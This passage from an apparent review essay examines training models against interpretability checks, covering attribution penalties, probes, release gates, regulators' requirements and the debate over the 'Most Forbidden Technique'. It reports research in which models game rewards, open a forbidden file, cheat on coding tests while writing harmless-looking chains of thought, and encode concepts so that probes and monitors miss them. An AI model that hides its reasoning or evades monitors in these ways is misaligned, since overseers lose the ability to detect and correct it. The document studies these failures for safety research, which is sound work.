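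Fel and colleagues estimated a direction from replies that gave in to a challenge and replies that held firm, then penalised the preference margin's attribution to that direction. With gradient times input as the attribution method, the 7-billion-parameter model kept nearly all the benchmark gains of preference training, while sycophancy stayed close to its earlier level. The same method worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters, with similar values of λ. Filtering the data or subtracting a sycophancy score from the reward had much the same effect as lowering the learning rate, which reduced sycophancy but also reduced the benchmark gains.

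Other attributions failed on this task, including Shuffle, which had been the best at DINOv2's middle layer. Fel and colleagues suspect that these methods need some visible sign of the behaviour in individual examples. An attribution method that works for one shortcut may therefore not work for another. The direction and the test both involve challenges to factual answers, so the results do not show whether the penalty reduces other kinds of sycophancy, such as flattery or agreement with a user's political views.

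To locate the change, Fel and colleagues copied layers from the penalised 7-billion-parameter model into one trained with ordinary preference training. Copying five consecutive layers, ending at or just after the penalised layer, reproduced about three-quarters of the reduction in sycophancy and had little effect on benchmark scores. Copying single layers from after the penalised layer reproduced none of the reduction. This suggests that the penalty worked mainly by changing what earlier layers wrote into the activation, and less by changing how later layers read it.

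### Five levels of monitoring

A probe that no longer finds a concept may be out of date, or the concept may be gone. Fel and colleagues separate these possibilities with five levels of monitoring, each of which keeps less of the original detector:

| Level | What the tester uses | What remains from the original detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original probe or direction | Direction, type of probe, layer and model |
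| 2 | A new linear probe at the same layer | Type of probe, layer and model |
| 3 | A new nonlinear probe at the same layer | Layer and model |
| 4 | A new probe at a different layer | Model |
| 5 | A separate model that reads the input or output | Nothing |

Refitting a probe means running labelled examples through the trained model and fitting a new detector to its activations. Success at level 5 does not show that the trained model itself represents the concept. A separate image classifier can detect water in a photograph even if the bird classifier has discarded that information.

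None of the levels measures whether the model relies on the concept. A probe shows whether information about the concept is present in an activation, but later layers may ignore that information. Whether a probe can read the concept is therefore not evidence of whether the penalty worked.

The plain gradient penalty produced the most convenient outcome on Waterbirds. When it was applied to the last layer, the classifier stopped relying on the original direction, which could still detect the background almost perfectly (AUROC near 1.0). Penalising gradient times input instead erased the background information. The average activations for water and land merged within each class, and even a newly trained nonlinear probe could not recover the background. This loss is harmless in a bird classifier but would be serious in a language model that has to recognise harmful requests in order to refuse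 them.

A concept can also survive in a form that only nonlinear probes can detect. Fel and colleagues found this with LEACE, which removes the linearly readable part of a concept instead of penalising its use. After they applied it at DINOv2's middle layer, the original direction had an AUROC of 0.44 and a new linear probe had 0.59, both close to chance, but nonlinear probes at the same layer scored above 0.98. Linear detection recovered within two layers, so the later layers had turned the information back into a linear form. The attribution penalties left the concept linearly readable at the middle layer, where the original direction kept an AUROC of at least 0.98.

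Sycophancy lay between levels 1 and 2. The concept had partly moved away from its original direction, whose AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931 during training, but a new linear probe still separated the two kinds of reply perfectly.

### Why the concept moves

Fel and colleagues explain the movement with a two-layer linear model. Let c be a relevant feature and u an unwanted one, independent and each with mean 0 and variance 1. The target is y = c + u. Each feature has its own hidden unit, h₁ = c and h₂ = u, and the output is h₁ + h₂. The developer then blocks h₂, which corresponds to an extremely strong penalty on that direction.

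The output becomes c, so the error, output minus target, is −u. Gradient descent changes the weight from u to h₁ in proportion to the average of −error × u, which is 1. After one step with a learning rate of 0.1, h₁ = c + 0.1u, so the output depends on u again, through a unit the developer did not block. If training continues, h₁ ends up weighting c and u equally, and the output's full dependence on u returns. The attribution along h₂ is zero throughout.

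In general, let W_u be the weights from the unwanted feature to the hidden layer, w the output weights, P the operation that removes the blocked direction, and δ the error. Under squared loss, W_u changes at the rate

dW_u/dt = −(Pw) · E[δu]

Pw is the part of the output layer that the developer left intact, which the model needs to read c. E[δu] measures how strongly the errors vary with the unwanted feature u. It is zero in a fully trained model and becomes large as soon as the developer blocks the old route. Neither factor depends on how much of u the model has already re-encoded, so the model starts re-encoding u at the first training step, even if nothing remains of the old representation.

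A penalty may therefore look successful after a short training run but much less so after a long one. Fel and colleagues solve a simplified case in which u correlates with the relevant features. The model first recovers quickly, partly by relying more on those correlated features, and then slowly shifts weight back to u. With a correlation of 0.95, stopping between the two phases would leave reliance on u at 53% of its original level and undo all but about 2% of the increase in loss. Training to convergence would restore reliance on u completely.

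The same movement occurred on Waterbirds. When the penalised direction stayed fixed, accuracy rose, but the direction representing the background moved away from it. An attribution check along the original direction would therefore overstate the improvement. Fel and colleagues then re-estimated the direction during training, using the same 64 pairs. When they updated it every 50 steps, worst-group accuracy, averaged over ten random seeds, rose from about 85% to about 95% after the first update and stayed there. When they updated it every 5,000 steps, attribution along the current direction dropped at each update and grew back before the next.

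Frequent updates carry a different risk. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) includes a warning that retraining a probe every 100 steps, for example, seems likely to produce models that probes cannot easily read. Fel and colleagues observed something similar when they repeatedly removed the unwanted feature's current direction from a small artificial network. The best possible accuracy was 0.806 with the feature and 0.652 without it.

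When they updated the direction at intervals of 20 steps or more, a linear probe still explained 90% to 93% of the feature's variance. A further removal of the direction lowered accuracy to about 0.50, so the network depended on what the probe found. When they updated it at intervals of 10 steps or fewer, the linear probe explained at most 1.4% of the variance, but accuracy was still 0.80 after a further removal. The network was using the feature almost fully, and a nonlinear probe explained 99% of its variance, so a tester who stopped at level 2 would have wrongly concluded that the feature was gone.

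These figures come from one run of a small network, and the step counts do not carry over to large models. The experiment also tested repeated removal rather than an attribution penalty. Still, it shows that re-estimating a linear direction can defeat linear monitoring without changing what the model uses.

### A score as a reward or as part of the gradient

Some specifications concern what a model does, not which evidence it uses. Fel and colleagues call this *expression*, as opposed to reliance, and penalise it with a probe's score instead of an attribution. Their experiments on expression help explain when a detector still works after a model has been trained against it.

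Suppose a language model produces an answer τ with probability π(τ), and a probe on the model's activations assigns it a cost C(τ). The gradient of the average cost has two parts:

∇E[C] = E[C(τ) ∇log π(τ)] + E[∇C(τ)]

The first part changes which answers the model tends to produce. The second changes the score that the same answer receives, by changing the activations that the probe reads. A developer who uses the score only as a reward keeps only the first part. Letting gradients flow through the score keeps both, which gives training a direct way to lower the score without improving the answer.

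Fel and colleagues compared the two by using reinforcement learning to train a model with 9 billion parameters on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model received an interval containing the target and an instruction not to open a file that held the exact value. Ordinary training raised the share of attempts that opened the file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. The penalty subtracted a probe's score for forbidden file access from the reward. In a third version, a separate frozen model read the answers and supplied the score.

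All three versions almost eliminated the behaviour within about ten updates, and by the end the model solved 96% to 98% of the puzzles without opening the file. A penalty along a random direction changed nothing, so the result depended on the concept. Discarding the attempts that opened the file worked in only one of three runs. The improvement also transferred to chess puzzles with a similar forbidden file. The penalised models opened that file in at most 0.4% of attempts, compared with 30% before training and 99% after ordinary training on Countdown.

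A model that solves a puzzle without the file may still be using another shortcut. In Countdown, the target was always the lowest number in the interval, so a model could earn the full reward by learning this pattern, which the penalty did not cover.

The three versions differed most in their effect on the original probe. Before training, it distinguished forbidden from permitted file access with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two classes) of 0.98. After 150 updates, this fell to 0.57 in the version where gradients flowed through the score, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing, but was still 0.87 to 0.90 in the other two. A newly fitted linear probe reached 0.97 to 0.98 in all three, so the information was still linearly readable. A developer relying on the original probe would have missed most of it in the version with those gradients and very little in the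 others.

Libon, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), an independent group, obtained a related result with harmful requests. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, they let gradients flow through a harmfulness probe during training. With a fixed probe, the training loss reached zero, but the models' average harmful compliance stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they updated the probe after every training step, harmful compliance fell substantially. New linear probes still detected harmfulness afterwards, with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the two models before training.

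Libon and colleagues also trained a model against probes for dishonesty. The model's honesty score under pressure rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, and new probes had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. In the harmfulness experiments, however, the models rarely refused outright and often produced garbled text or changed the subject. When asked how to make a bomb, one model gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, treating "bomb" as slang for a delicious dish.

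When Fel and colleagues repeated the harmfulness experiment, they also tested the original probe. When training used gradients through the probe's score, the original probe's AUROC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 steps, whether or not the training probe was updated, while a new linear probe reached 0.84 to 0.86. When the score was used only as a reward, the original probe stayed at 0.84 to 0.86. The two groups' findings are consistent. Gradients through the score can ruin the original detector and leave the concept accessible to a new one. Fel and colleagues ran each setting only once, so small differences between settings mean little.

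A detector can keep working while the model becomes less useful. Fel and colleagues also computed rewards from a frozen copy of the original model, whose representations training could not alter. In long runs, the original probe kept an AUROC of about 0.85, but answers to harmful requests turned into long moral lectures or strings of refusals. The two models answered only 40% and 58% of a set of safe requests. They had learned to write text that scored well with the frozen copy, so protecting the probe moved the problem from the activations to the answers.

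### Limits and a test with retraining

Fel and colleagues do not claim their list of outcomes is complete. A model might combine an unwanted concept with several others, or spread it across layers or word positions, and finding it would then take different probes. Their method also assumes that one direction, or a few, captures the concept well enough to penalise. They describe monitoring the largest models, over their longer training runs, as an open question. Their results on language models of up to 32 billion parameters extend the evidence well beyond bird pictures, but the detailed comparison of monitoring during sycophancy training comes from a single run of the smallest model.

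Deng, Lin and Yang (2026), in *BiasFlow*, provide independent evidence on a similar penalty. They penalise the distance between the average activations of images with and without an attribute, separately within each class. With C classes, d activation values and average activations μ, the penalty is

(1/C) Σ_c ‖μ(c, with attribute) − μ(c, without attribute)‖² / d

The penalty acts on how a network represents the attribute, not on how much the attribute contributes to the output. Deng and colleagues caution that a lower score only confirms that training reduced the penalised quantity. The score falls when the activations shrink, even if larger weights in the next layer keep every prediction the same. Equal averages can also hide differences in the spread of the activations.

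Their main test therefore freezes the trained network and fits a new final classifier to the original biased data. The task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, few of whom were blond men. A network trained to do well on its worst group had a worst-group accuracy of 86.3% with its own classifier. With a new classifier trained on the biased data, this fell to 40.7%, about the same as for an ordinarily trained network. Adding the penalty raised worst-group accuracy with the new classifier to 64.1% and lowered the accuracy of a probe for the person's recorded sex from 92.5% to 72.2%.

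The attribute was harder to read after training with the penalty, but it had not disappeared. Deng and colleagues point out that neither measurement shows whether the original classifier used it, and their results on other tasks were mixed. Still, the retraining test shows a drawback of leaving a concept readable. Developers can use the remaining information to monitor the concept, but further training can also make the model depend on it again if the new data contain the same shortcut.

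## Attribution checks as a condition for release

Requiring a model to pass an attribution check before release selects for models that pass, even though the network isn't trained on the attribution score. A team whose model fails can try another random seed, a different learning rate or more tightly cropped images, and stop as soon as a version passes.

### The arithmetic of trying again

Suppose an attribution check wrongly passes 5% of models that rely on a shortcut, and a team submits 20 candidates that all rely on one. If the check's errors are independent, the chance that all 20 fail is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the chance that at least one passes is 64%. That chance would be 23% with five candidates and 95% with 60.

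The errors will rarely be fully independent, because the candidates share their training data and usually their architecture. If the errors are fully dependent, the check misjudges either all 20 candidates or none of them, and 20 attempts have the same 5% chance as one. For most projects, the chance will fall between these two figures.

The same thing happens when a gate sets a minimum score. Suppose 20 versions of a pneumothorax classifier all rely on the chest drain to the same degree, but noise in the maps makes their attribution mass vary around 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.05. A gate set at 0.58 would reject a randomly chosen version about 95% of the time. But the highest-scoring of the 20 would average about 0.59 and pass about two times in three, even though it relies on the drain as much as the rest. The highest score is also a poor guide to performance, since Ferreira and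 colleagues found no correlation between plausibility and F1 on new reviews.

The probability that an accepted model is faulty also depends on how many candidates are faulty to begin with. Suppose 30% are, and the check passes 95% of sound models and 10% of faulty ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, 665 sound and 30 faulty models pass, so 4% of accepted models are faulty. Now suppose developers start using the check as a training target, which raises the pass rate of faulty models to 70%. The check then accepts 210 faulty models and the same 665 sound ones, so the faulty share rises to 24%. The overall pass rate rises from 69.5% to 87.5%. A manager who tracked only that rate would think the models had improved, although 30% of candidates are still faulty.

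Repeated attempts can do the same damage even when no model is trained on the check. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 teams, 300 have a shortcut in their data that makes every version they train faulty, and the other 700 produce only sound versions. Each team may submit up to 12 versions, and the check's errors are independent. Each faulty version still has only a 10% chance of passing, but 72% of the affected teams will have one pass.

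| Situation | Sound models accepted | Faulty models accepted | Faulty share of accepted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no training on the check | 665 | 30 | 4% |
| One attempt, after training on the check | 665 | 210 | 24% |
| Up to 12 attempts, no training on the check | 700 | 215 | 24% |

Retrying is harmless if each attempt has an independent chance of being sound. The essay *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* discusses tests for AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. In its example, only 10% of the available training methods produce a sound system, and the test passes 90% of sound systems and 10% of unsound ones. A developer who keeps trying methods at random until one passes ends up with a sound system 50% of the time, the same probability Bayes' rule gives for a single attempt that passes. By the same reasoning, if every new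 version of a classifier had an independent 70% chance of being sound, the first one to pass would be faulty only 4% of the time, however many attempts came before it. The essay therefore favours using such tests to accept or reject finished models and keeping them out of training.

The essay concedes that developers don't sample at random, because they use earlier scores to decide what to try next. A reader's comment beneath it adds that training methods tend to succeed or fail together. Both points apply strongly to attribution checks. If chest drains predict the diagnosis in the training images, they do so for every seed and learning rate, so the third row of the table is usually the more realistic model. Retrying helps when the new attempt changes the cause of the fault, for example by adding X-rays of untreated patients. Otherwise, it mostly gives the model another chance to pass by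 luck.

A gatekeeper could compensate for repeated attempts by making the gate stricter. To keep the chance of a wrong pass at 5% over 20 independent attempts, the gate could pass only 0.26% of faulty models at each attempt. A stricter gate would also reject more sound models, and someone would have to show that it met the 0.26% limit. If none of 59 known faulty models passes, the gatekeeper can be 95% confident that the true pass rate is below 5%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.26% would take more than 1,100 faulty models with no passes. Those models would also have to come from the same training procedure as the candidates, because a rate measured on ordinary models cannot be assumed to hold for models trained on the check.

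### Detecting a shortcut that nobody has named

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, built models with known faults and tested whether explanations reveal them. They did not train any of the models on an attribution check, so their results show how well attribution maps work on models that have not been optimized to pass one.

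Adebayo and colleagues trained models to judge a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grade arthritis in knee X-rays, or recognise ten breeds of dog. They planted a shortcut in the training images of one class, using a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a model had learned the shortcut, they added it to images that the model did not assign to that class and counted how often the prediction switched to the class. They treated a model as faulty if this happened more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it happened less than 10% of the time for every shortcut and class. Because this test changes the shortcut itself, it doesn't depend on any attribution method.

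They then used the structural similarity index to measure how closely each attribution map resembled an ideal map that highlights only the shortcut. The index is 1 for identical images and well below 0.1 for random ones. They describe 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the results for images with a hospital tag. In each cell, the first number is for models that rely on the tag and the second is for models that do not. Guided backpropagation is a version of the input gradient that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network.

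| Attribution method | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The maps of faulty models resemble the ideal map moderately or strongly in most cases, but the maps of sound models resemble it nearly as much. With input gradients on dogs, the sound model's map was even closer to the ideal than the faulty model's. A release check that rejected models whose maps highlighted the tag would therefore reject many sound models or let many faulty ones through. Some of the similarity may come from large areas that are dark in both maps, so the similarity scores probably overstate how strongly sound models' maps highlighted the tag. Adebayo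 and colleagues still conclude that these methods are prone to false alarms.

These comparisons require images with the tag, but a tester who doesn't know about the tag may look only at images without it. On those images, the maps of faulty and sound models had a similarity of 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the methods and 0.64 to 0.75 for guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues infer that testers could not rely on the maps to reveal the fault. The evidence for this is stronger for guided backpropagation, whose maps differed little. The other maps did differ, since a similarity of 0.32 to 0.42 counts as weak on their own scale. But someone testing a single model has no sound version to compare it with, and would need to know how much the maps of two sound models normally differ.

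The blurred background was harder still. All four attribution methods struggled to reveal it, even when the tester knew what to look for.

A mask helps with part of this problem. If a radiologist has outlined the relevant bones, attribution on a hospital tag counts against the model even if nobody thought to check for tags. But the test images still have to include the tag, and Adebayo and colleagues advise computing the map for the class that the shortcut indicates. A release check that used only clean images, or only maps for the other classes, could miss the fault.

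Testers who use concept-based tests must still guess what a model might rely on. Adebayo and colleagues also tried TCAV, which measures how strongly a class score depends on a concept the tester chooses. It revealed reliance on the tag and the stripes when they tested for these directly, but not reliance on the blur. When they tested only clinical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the scores for faulty and sound models looked alike.

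### What reviewers do with the maps

In many release checks, a person will look at the attribution maps and decide whether to release the model. Adebayo and colleagues ran an experiment with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Each participant rated how likely they were to recommend dog-breed classifiers for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The experimenters warned one of two randomly assigned groups about possible shortcuts. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, the training images with the most influence on a prediction, or only the predictions. The table shows median ratings.

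| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, participants who saw only predictions rated the faulty model 4, while those who saw any of the three explanations rated it 3. A 3 is the middle of the scale, so the explanations did not lead participants to reject the model. Adebayo and colleagues found that participants clearly rejected a faulty model only when they had received a warning and saw TCAV scores. Attribution maps did not lead to rejection even with a warning.

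Radiologists or process engineers who know their images well might do better than these participants, and a numerical comparison with a mask doesn't depend on anyone's attention. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on the same task, detecting shortcuts that the tester doesn't know about, and concludes, more hopefully, that some types may be effective. Even so, a gatekeeper can't assume that a reviewer who approves a set of maps would have noticed a shortcut.

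### Adding a faithfulness score to the gate

A gatekeeper who doubts the maps might also require evidence that they are faithful. For text classifiers, two common scores come from the ERASER benchmark, a collection of tasks for evaluating explanations. Let x be the text, e the words that the explanation highlights, and f the probability the model gives to its original prediction:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without e)

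sufficiency = f(e alone) − f(x)

If the highlighted words were what the model used, removing them should lower its confidence, and keeping only those words should preserve it. The second formula follows Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), who reversed the sign of the benchmark's original definition in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* so that a higher number is better for both scores. The sum of the two scores cannot exceed 1, because f(x) cancels out.

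Hsia and colleagues showed that these scores can rise without any improvement in the explanations. On film reviews, the comprehensiveness of attention-based explanations rose from 0.18 to 0.89, while the model's F1 score stayed at 92.4% and its predictions and explanations for ordinary reviews did not change. The next table gives results for four kinds of explanation, each made up of the top 10% of the words or word parts. BoolQ is a set of yes/no questions about short passages.

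| Explanation | Film reviews: comprehensiveness | Film reviews: sum of both scores | BoolQ: comprehensiveness | BoolQ: sum of both scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 → 0.89 | 0.07 → 0.80 | 0.05 → 0.59 | 0.04 → 0.75 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 → 0.83 | 0.18 → 0.74 | 0.03 → 0.73 | 0.04 → 0.98 |
| LIME | 0.38 → 0.82 | 0.37 → 0.82 | 0.09 → 0.73 | 0.16 → 1.00 |
| Random words | 0.01 → 0.65 | −0.05 → 0.77 | 0.01 → 0.65 | −0.05 → 0.77 |

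On average, comprehensiveness rose by 0.59 on film reviews and 0.63 on BoolQ, while sufficiency rose by only 0.05 and 0.20. Sufficiency had less room to improve on film reviews because the original model was already 86% confident on average when it saw only the highlighted words. The randomly chosen words in the last row contain no information about what the model uses, yet after optimisation they scored 0.65 for comprehensiveness on film reviews. The best genuine method had scored 0.38 before optimisation. A release gate set at 0.5 would therefore have rejected every genuine method in the table before optimisation and accepted the random words after it.

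A second benchmark, EVAL-X, scores the highlighted words with a separately trained model to catch explanations that merely encode the prediction. It also failed to catch them when Hsia and colleagues produced explanations that depended on nothing about the classifier except its predicted label. With 100 highlighted tokens, the separate model recovered the correct label 92.4% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the classifier itself. With ten tokens, the figure was 83.7%, still within the 10% drop that Hsia and colleagues allowed before counting an explanation as caught.

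These were deliberate attempts to raise the scores, so they show how far a score can diverge from what it should measure, not how far it would in ordinary development. Hsia and colleagues don't regard such attempts as cheating, because they think a benchmark exists to make people compete for higher scores. In their view, a good benchmark makes that competition produce better technology, as the effort to reduce errors on ImageNet photographs improved computer vision. The same standard suits a release gate, because teams will work to pass it. It favours accuracy on images with a randomised shortcut over an attribution score, since a team can raise that accuracy only by making better predictions on those images.

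A developer with a motive can also alter a model's attributions while leaving its predictions almost unchanged, as Sarpong and Commey point out in their survey.

### What regulators ask for

European medicines regulators come closest to asking for an attribution check. *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the medicinal product lifecycle*, a reflection paper, sets out the European Medicines Agency's (EMA) current thinking on AI, from drug discovery to monitoring after approval. EMA prefers transparent models but may accept opaque ones if developers can show that transparent models perform poorly or are not robust enough. Developers should then provide SHAP or LIME analyses whenever possible, both for the model as a whole and for individual predictions in use. For image models, they should use saliency, class activation or attention maps to check that the model takes its features from relevant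 parts of the image.

That last request is effectively for an attribution check, and it depends on the maps being faithful enough to verify anything. Attention maps are a doubtful choice because Ferreira and colleagues' classifiers easily learned to match human rationales in their last attention layer without changing much elsewhere.

A draft rule for medicine factories would make reviewing attributions part of approving a model. *Annex 22*, published for consultation in July 2025 by PIC/S, an international co-operation scheme for medicines inspectors, would extend the European guidelines on good manufacturing practice to AI. It covers models that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, for example by accepting or rejecting products. During testing, the system should record which features contributed to each decision, using SHAP, LIME or heat maps where applicable.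 Someone must then review whether those features are relevant and appropriate before the company approves the test results.

The draft is not yet in force. EMA held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 to gather expert evidence for the annex. In August, the trade publication PharmTech (2026) still described the annex as a draft and reported that EMA was reconsidering its exclusion of generative AI from critical uses.

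*Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* reports on a March 2025 workshop held by MHRA, the British regulator of medical devices. MHRA says the report is not formal policy. According to the report, the guide BS/AAMI 34971:2023, which applies a risk-management standard for medical devices to machine learning, recommends that explanations include feature weightings where possible. If a model uses blood pressure and cholesterol, the explanation should show how much weight each has. If a system is too opaque for a full explanation, the manufacturer should justify this and reduce the resulting risks. The report suggests that SHAP can give regulators confidence that a model bases its decisions on real data. It also lists a problem from earlier MHRA work, that explanation methods often add another layer of interpretation instead of showing how the model works.

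The EU's AI Act is broader and less specific. Article 13 of the text adopted in 2024 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that deploy them to interpret their output, but it doesn't prescribe an attribution method or a score. These obligations don't apply yet because an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley, postponed them. They will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's (2026) summary of the vote, and to high-risk AI embedded in products from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a federation of leasing associations.

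None of these documents sets a pass mark for attribution, such as a minimum attribution mass. The contrast with predictive performance is clearest in the draft Annex 22. Before testing begins, the company must define measures such as sensitivity or F1 and set acceptance values at least as good as the performance of the process the model replaces. For attributions, the draft requires only a review. One advantage of having no threshold is that developers can't tune a model to just pass it. But a reviewer's approval can also become a target, because a team that learns which maps reviewers like will select for them.

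Some of the rules would limit this selection. Under the draft Annex 22, a model's developers must never have had access to test data split off from a common pool, and the company must record which data it used for testing, when, and how many times. An inspector could then tell how many attempts a model took to pass. The company must also approve a test plan in advance and investigate any failure to meet the acceptance criteria. EMA's reflection paper is stricter about repeated attempts. If a model performs unsatisfactorily and needs further development, the developer must test the next version on a completely new test set.

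A new test set protects against a model that passed because the maps for one particular set of images happened to look good, but not against a blind spot in the attribution method. If a network detects chest drains with a saturated unit, the input gradient on the drain will be close to zero on new X-rays too, and the model will pass again.

The draft's independence rules also apply to the data, not the criterion. A company could train a model to produce acceptable SHAP maps on its training images, then submit SHAP maps of untouched test images for review, while still complying with these rules. The draft does not require the company to tell the reviewer that the maps were a training target.

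## Whether to train on interpretability checks at all

A reviewer who approves a set of attribution maps learns less from them if the company trained the model to produce acceptable maps. It would help if the company disclosed this training. A stricter rule is never to train on a check that people will later use for inspection. Language model researchers have debated this rule since 2025.

The best-known statement of the case against training on interpretability checks is Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025). Mowshowitz wants developers to train only on a model's output, and never on a technique used to analyse how the model produced it. He argues that developers need such techniques to find out that a model is misbehaving, and that training on one teaches the model to defeat it. The essay also quotes a milder version from 2022 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says that optimising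 against a detector of unaligned thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect.

The milder version fits attribution penalties well. It predicts that a model will rely somewhat less on the shortcut while its attribution map improves by more, as happened on the clothing benchmark. Mowshowitz's conclusion that developers rapidly lose sight of what the model is doing also assumes that the check was informative before training, that evading it is easier than giving up the behaviour, and that no other test would expose the behaviour. How far these assumptions hold depends on the kind of check.

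### Evidence from written reasoning

Mowshowitz relies mainly on an OpenAI experiment with reasoning models, which write out a *chain of thought* before they answer. The models wrote code that had to pass automatic tests, and they sometimes cheated, for example by making the program exit before a test could fail. A monitor read the chain of thought and flagged plans to cheat. When OpenAI included the monitor's verdicts in the reward, the model at first became more capable without cheating more. Later in training, it cheated while writing harmless-looking reasoning, and the monitor missed the cheating. OpenAI therefore recommended against strong optimisation pressure on the chain of thought.

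This result does not transfer directly to attribution maps, because the checks read different things.

| Check | What it reads | How a model can satisfy it and keep the behaviour | Usual training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor of written reasoning | Text that the model writes | Leave a step out or word it harmlessly | Reward only |
| Probe | Activations at one layer | Encode the concept in another direction, layer or nonlinear form | Reward, or gradients through the probe |
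| Attribution map | The model's response to its input, as the tester calculates it | Flatten the response near the training examples, or read the shortcut from unmarked parts | Gradients through the map |

An attribution map is harder to evade than a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning. A model can omit a step from that reasoning if it can carry out the step internally, but the tester calculates the input gradient from the same network that makes the prediction. However, gradient descent can adjust a map directly, whereas a reward only makes some texts more likely than others, so the model must first happen to write something that gets past the monitor. OpenAI's result therefore can't be used to estimate how much training an attribution map can undergo before it stops showing what the model uses.

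The checks differ most on the third premise. OpenAI could count the cheating because its test task made cheating easy to recognise in the code, and it warned that such a measure may be impossible to construct in practice. When the shortcut is known, such as a chest drain, a tester can erase it from the image and run the model again. If training on the map spoiled it, the tester would mainly lose the chance to notice shortcuts that nobody has named. Adebayo and colleagues found that maps were poor at revealing such shortcuts even in models that had not been trained on the maps, so for image classifiers the rule protects something of limited value.

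Training only on outputs may not keep an interpretability check reliable. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that chains of thought can become misleading even when the training monitor has access only to the final output. A model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may generalise to safe-looking reasoning. Also, each word depends on the words before it, so safe-looking reasoning makes a safe answer more likely, and rewarding the answer reinforces the reasoning too. This second mechanism requires a model that takes its own earlier text as input, which an image classifier does not do. The first could have a counterpart in attribution maps, but these experiments did not test for one.

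Evan Hubinger of Anthropic adds, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, that a sufficiently capable deceptive model could keep its deception out of the chain of thought even if it was never trained against a monitor. Keeping a check out of training preserves whatever value the check had, but that value may be small.

### Arguments for training on internals

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, opposes a general ban on training on interpretability checks. In a passage quoted in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), Nanda argues that all training optimises some proxy for the desired behaviour. Nanda considers it an unsettled empirical question whether outputs make a safer target than internals. Some requirements are easier to specify through internals, such as whether a model did something for the right reasons. For example, if every training patient with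 a collapsed lung has a drain and no other patient does, the labels cannot specify that the model should look for the collapsed lung rather than use the drain as a shortcut.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* favours training on some proxies, partly because its author considers current language models mostly aligned after training on human and AI ratings. That reason does not apply to a classifier whose training data contains a shortcut, because ordinary training on that data teaches the classifier to rely on the shortcut. The essay also cites John Wentworth, who objects even to training against detectors of bad outputs, because this rewards bad behaviour that looks good. If Wentworth is right, training only against those detectors does not avoid the problem.

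Whether a penalty changes the model's behaviour or only the evidence of it depends on which raises the task loss less. Let a be the increase in task loss if the model gives up the shortcut, and b the increase if it keeps using the shortcut in a form the check doesn't detect. Under a strong penalty, giving up the shortcut yields the lower total loss if a < b, and evading the check does if b < a. When a saturated hidden unit hides the shortcut from the check, b is close to zero. When training includes copies with the whole drain erased and requires the same diagnosis, b is large, because a network that still depends on the drain makes errors on those copies. In the Countdown experiment, a was close to zero, because the model could solve the puzzles without opening the forbidden file.

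A developer who wants to train on a check should therefore be able to explain why the model would score worse in training by evading it than by behaving as intended. But this compares only the best solution of each kind, and training may settle on whichever is easier to reach. OpenAI's model improved first and learned to evade the monitor later, so a small amount of training may help even where b < a.

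Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, accepts Mowshowitz's argument for language models but describes a design that avoids the most obvious form of that argument. He bases the design on human compassion. People feel bad when they learn that a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward system must respond to what they believe. Byrnes thinks that the brain stores beliefs and desires separately and that this reward directly updates only the desires. If so, nothing pushes the beliefs towards a form that the reward system cannot read.

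An experiment by Fel and colleagues used nearly this arrangement. When they trained only the classifier on top of frozen layers, the penalties still worked, and the background remained detectable because training could not alter the activations that the probe used.

Byrnes later added the qualification that the reward will make a deceptive plan more frequent if the plan already exists and escapes the detector, even though the reward did not create it. Similarly, a nonlinear classifier on frozen layers could switch to another trace of the background that those layers already contain.

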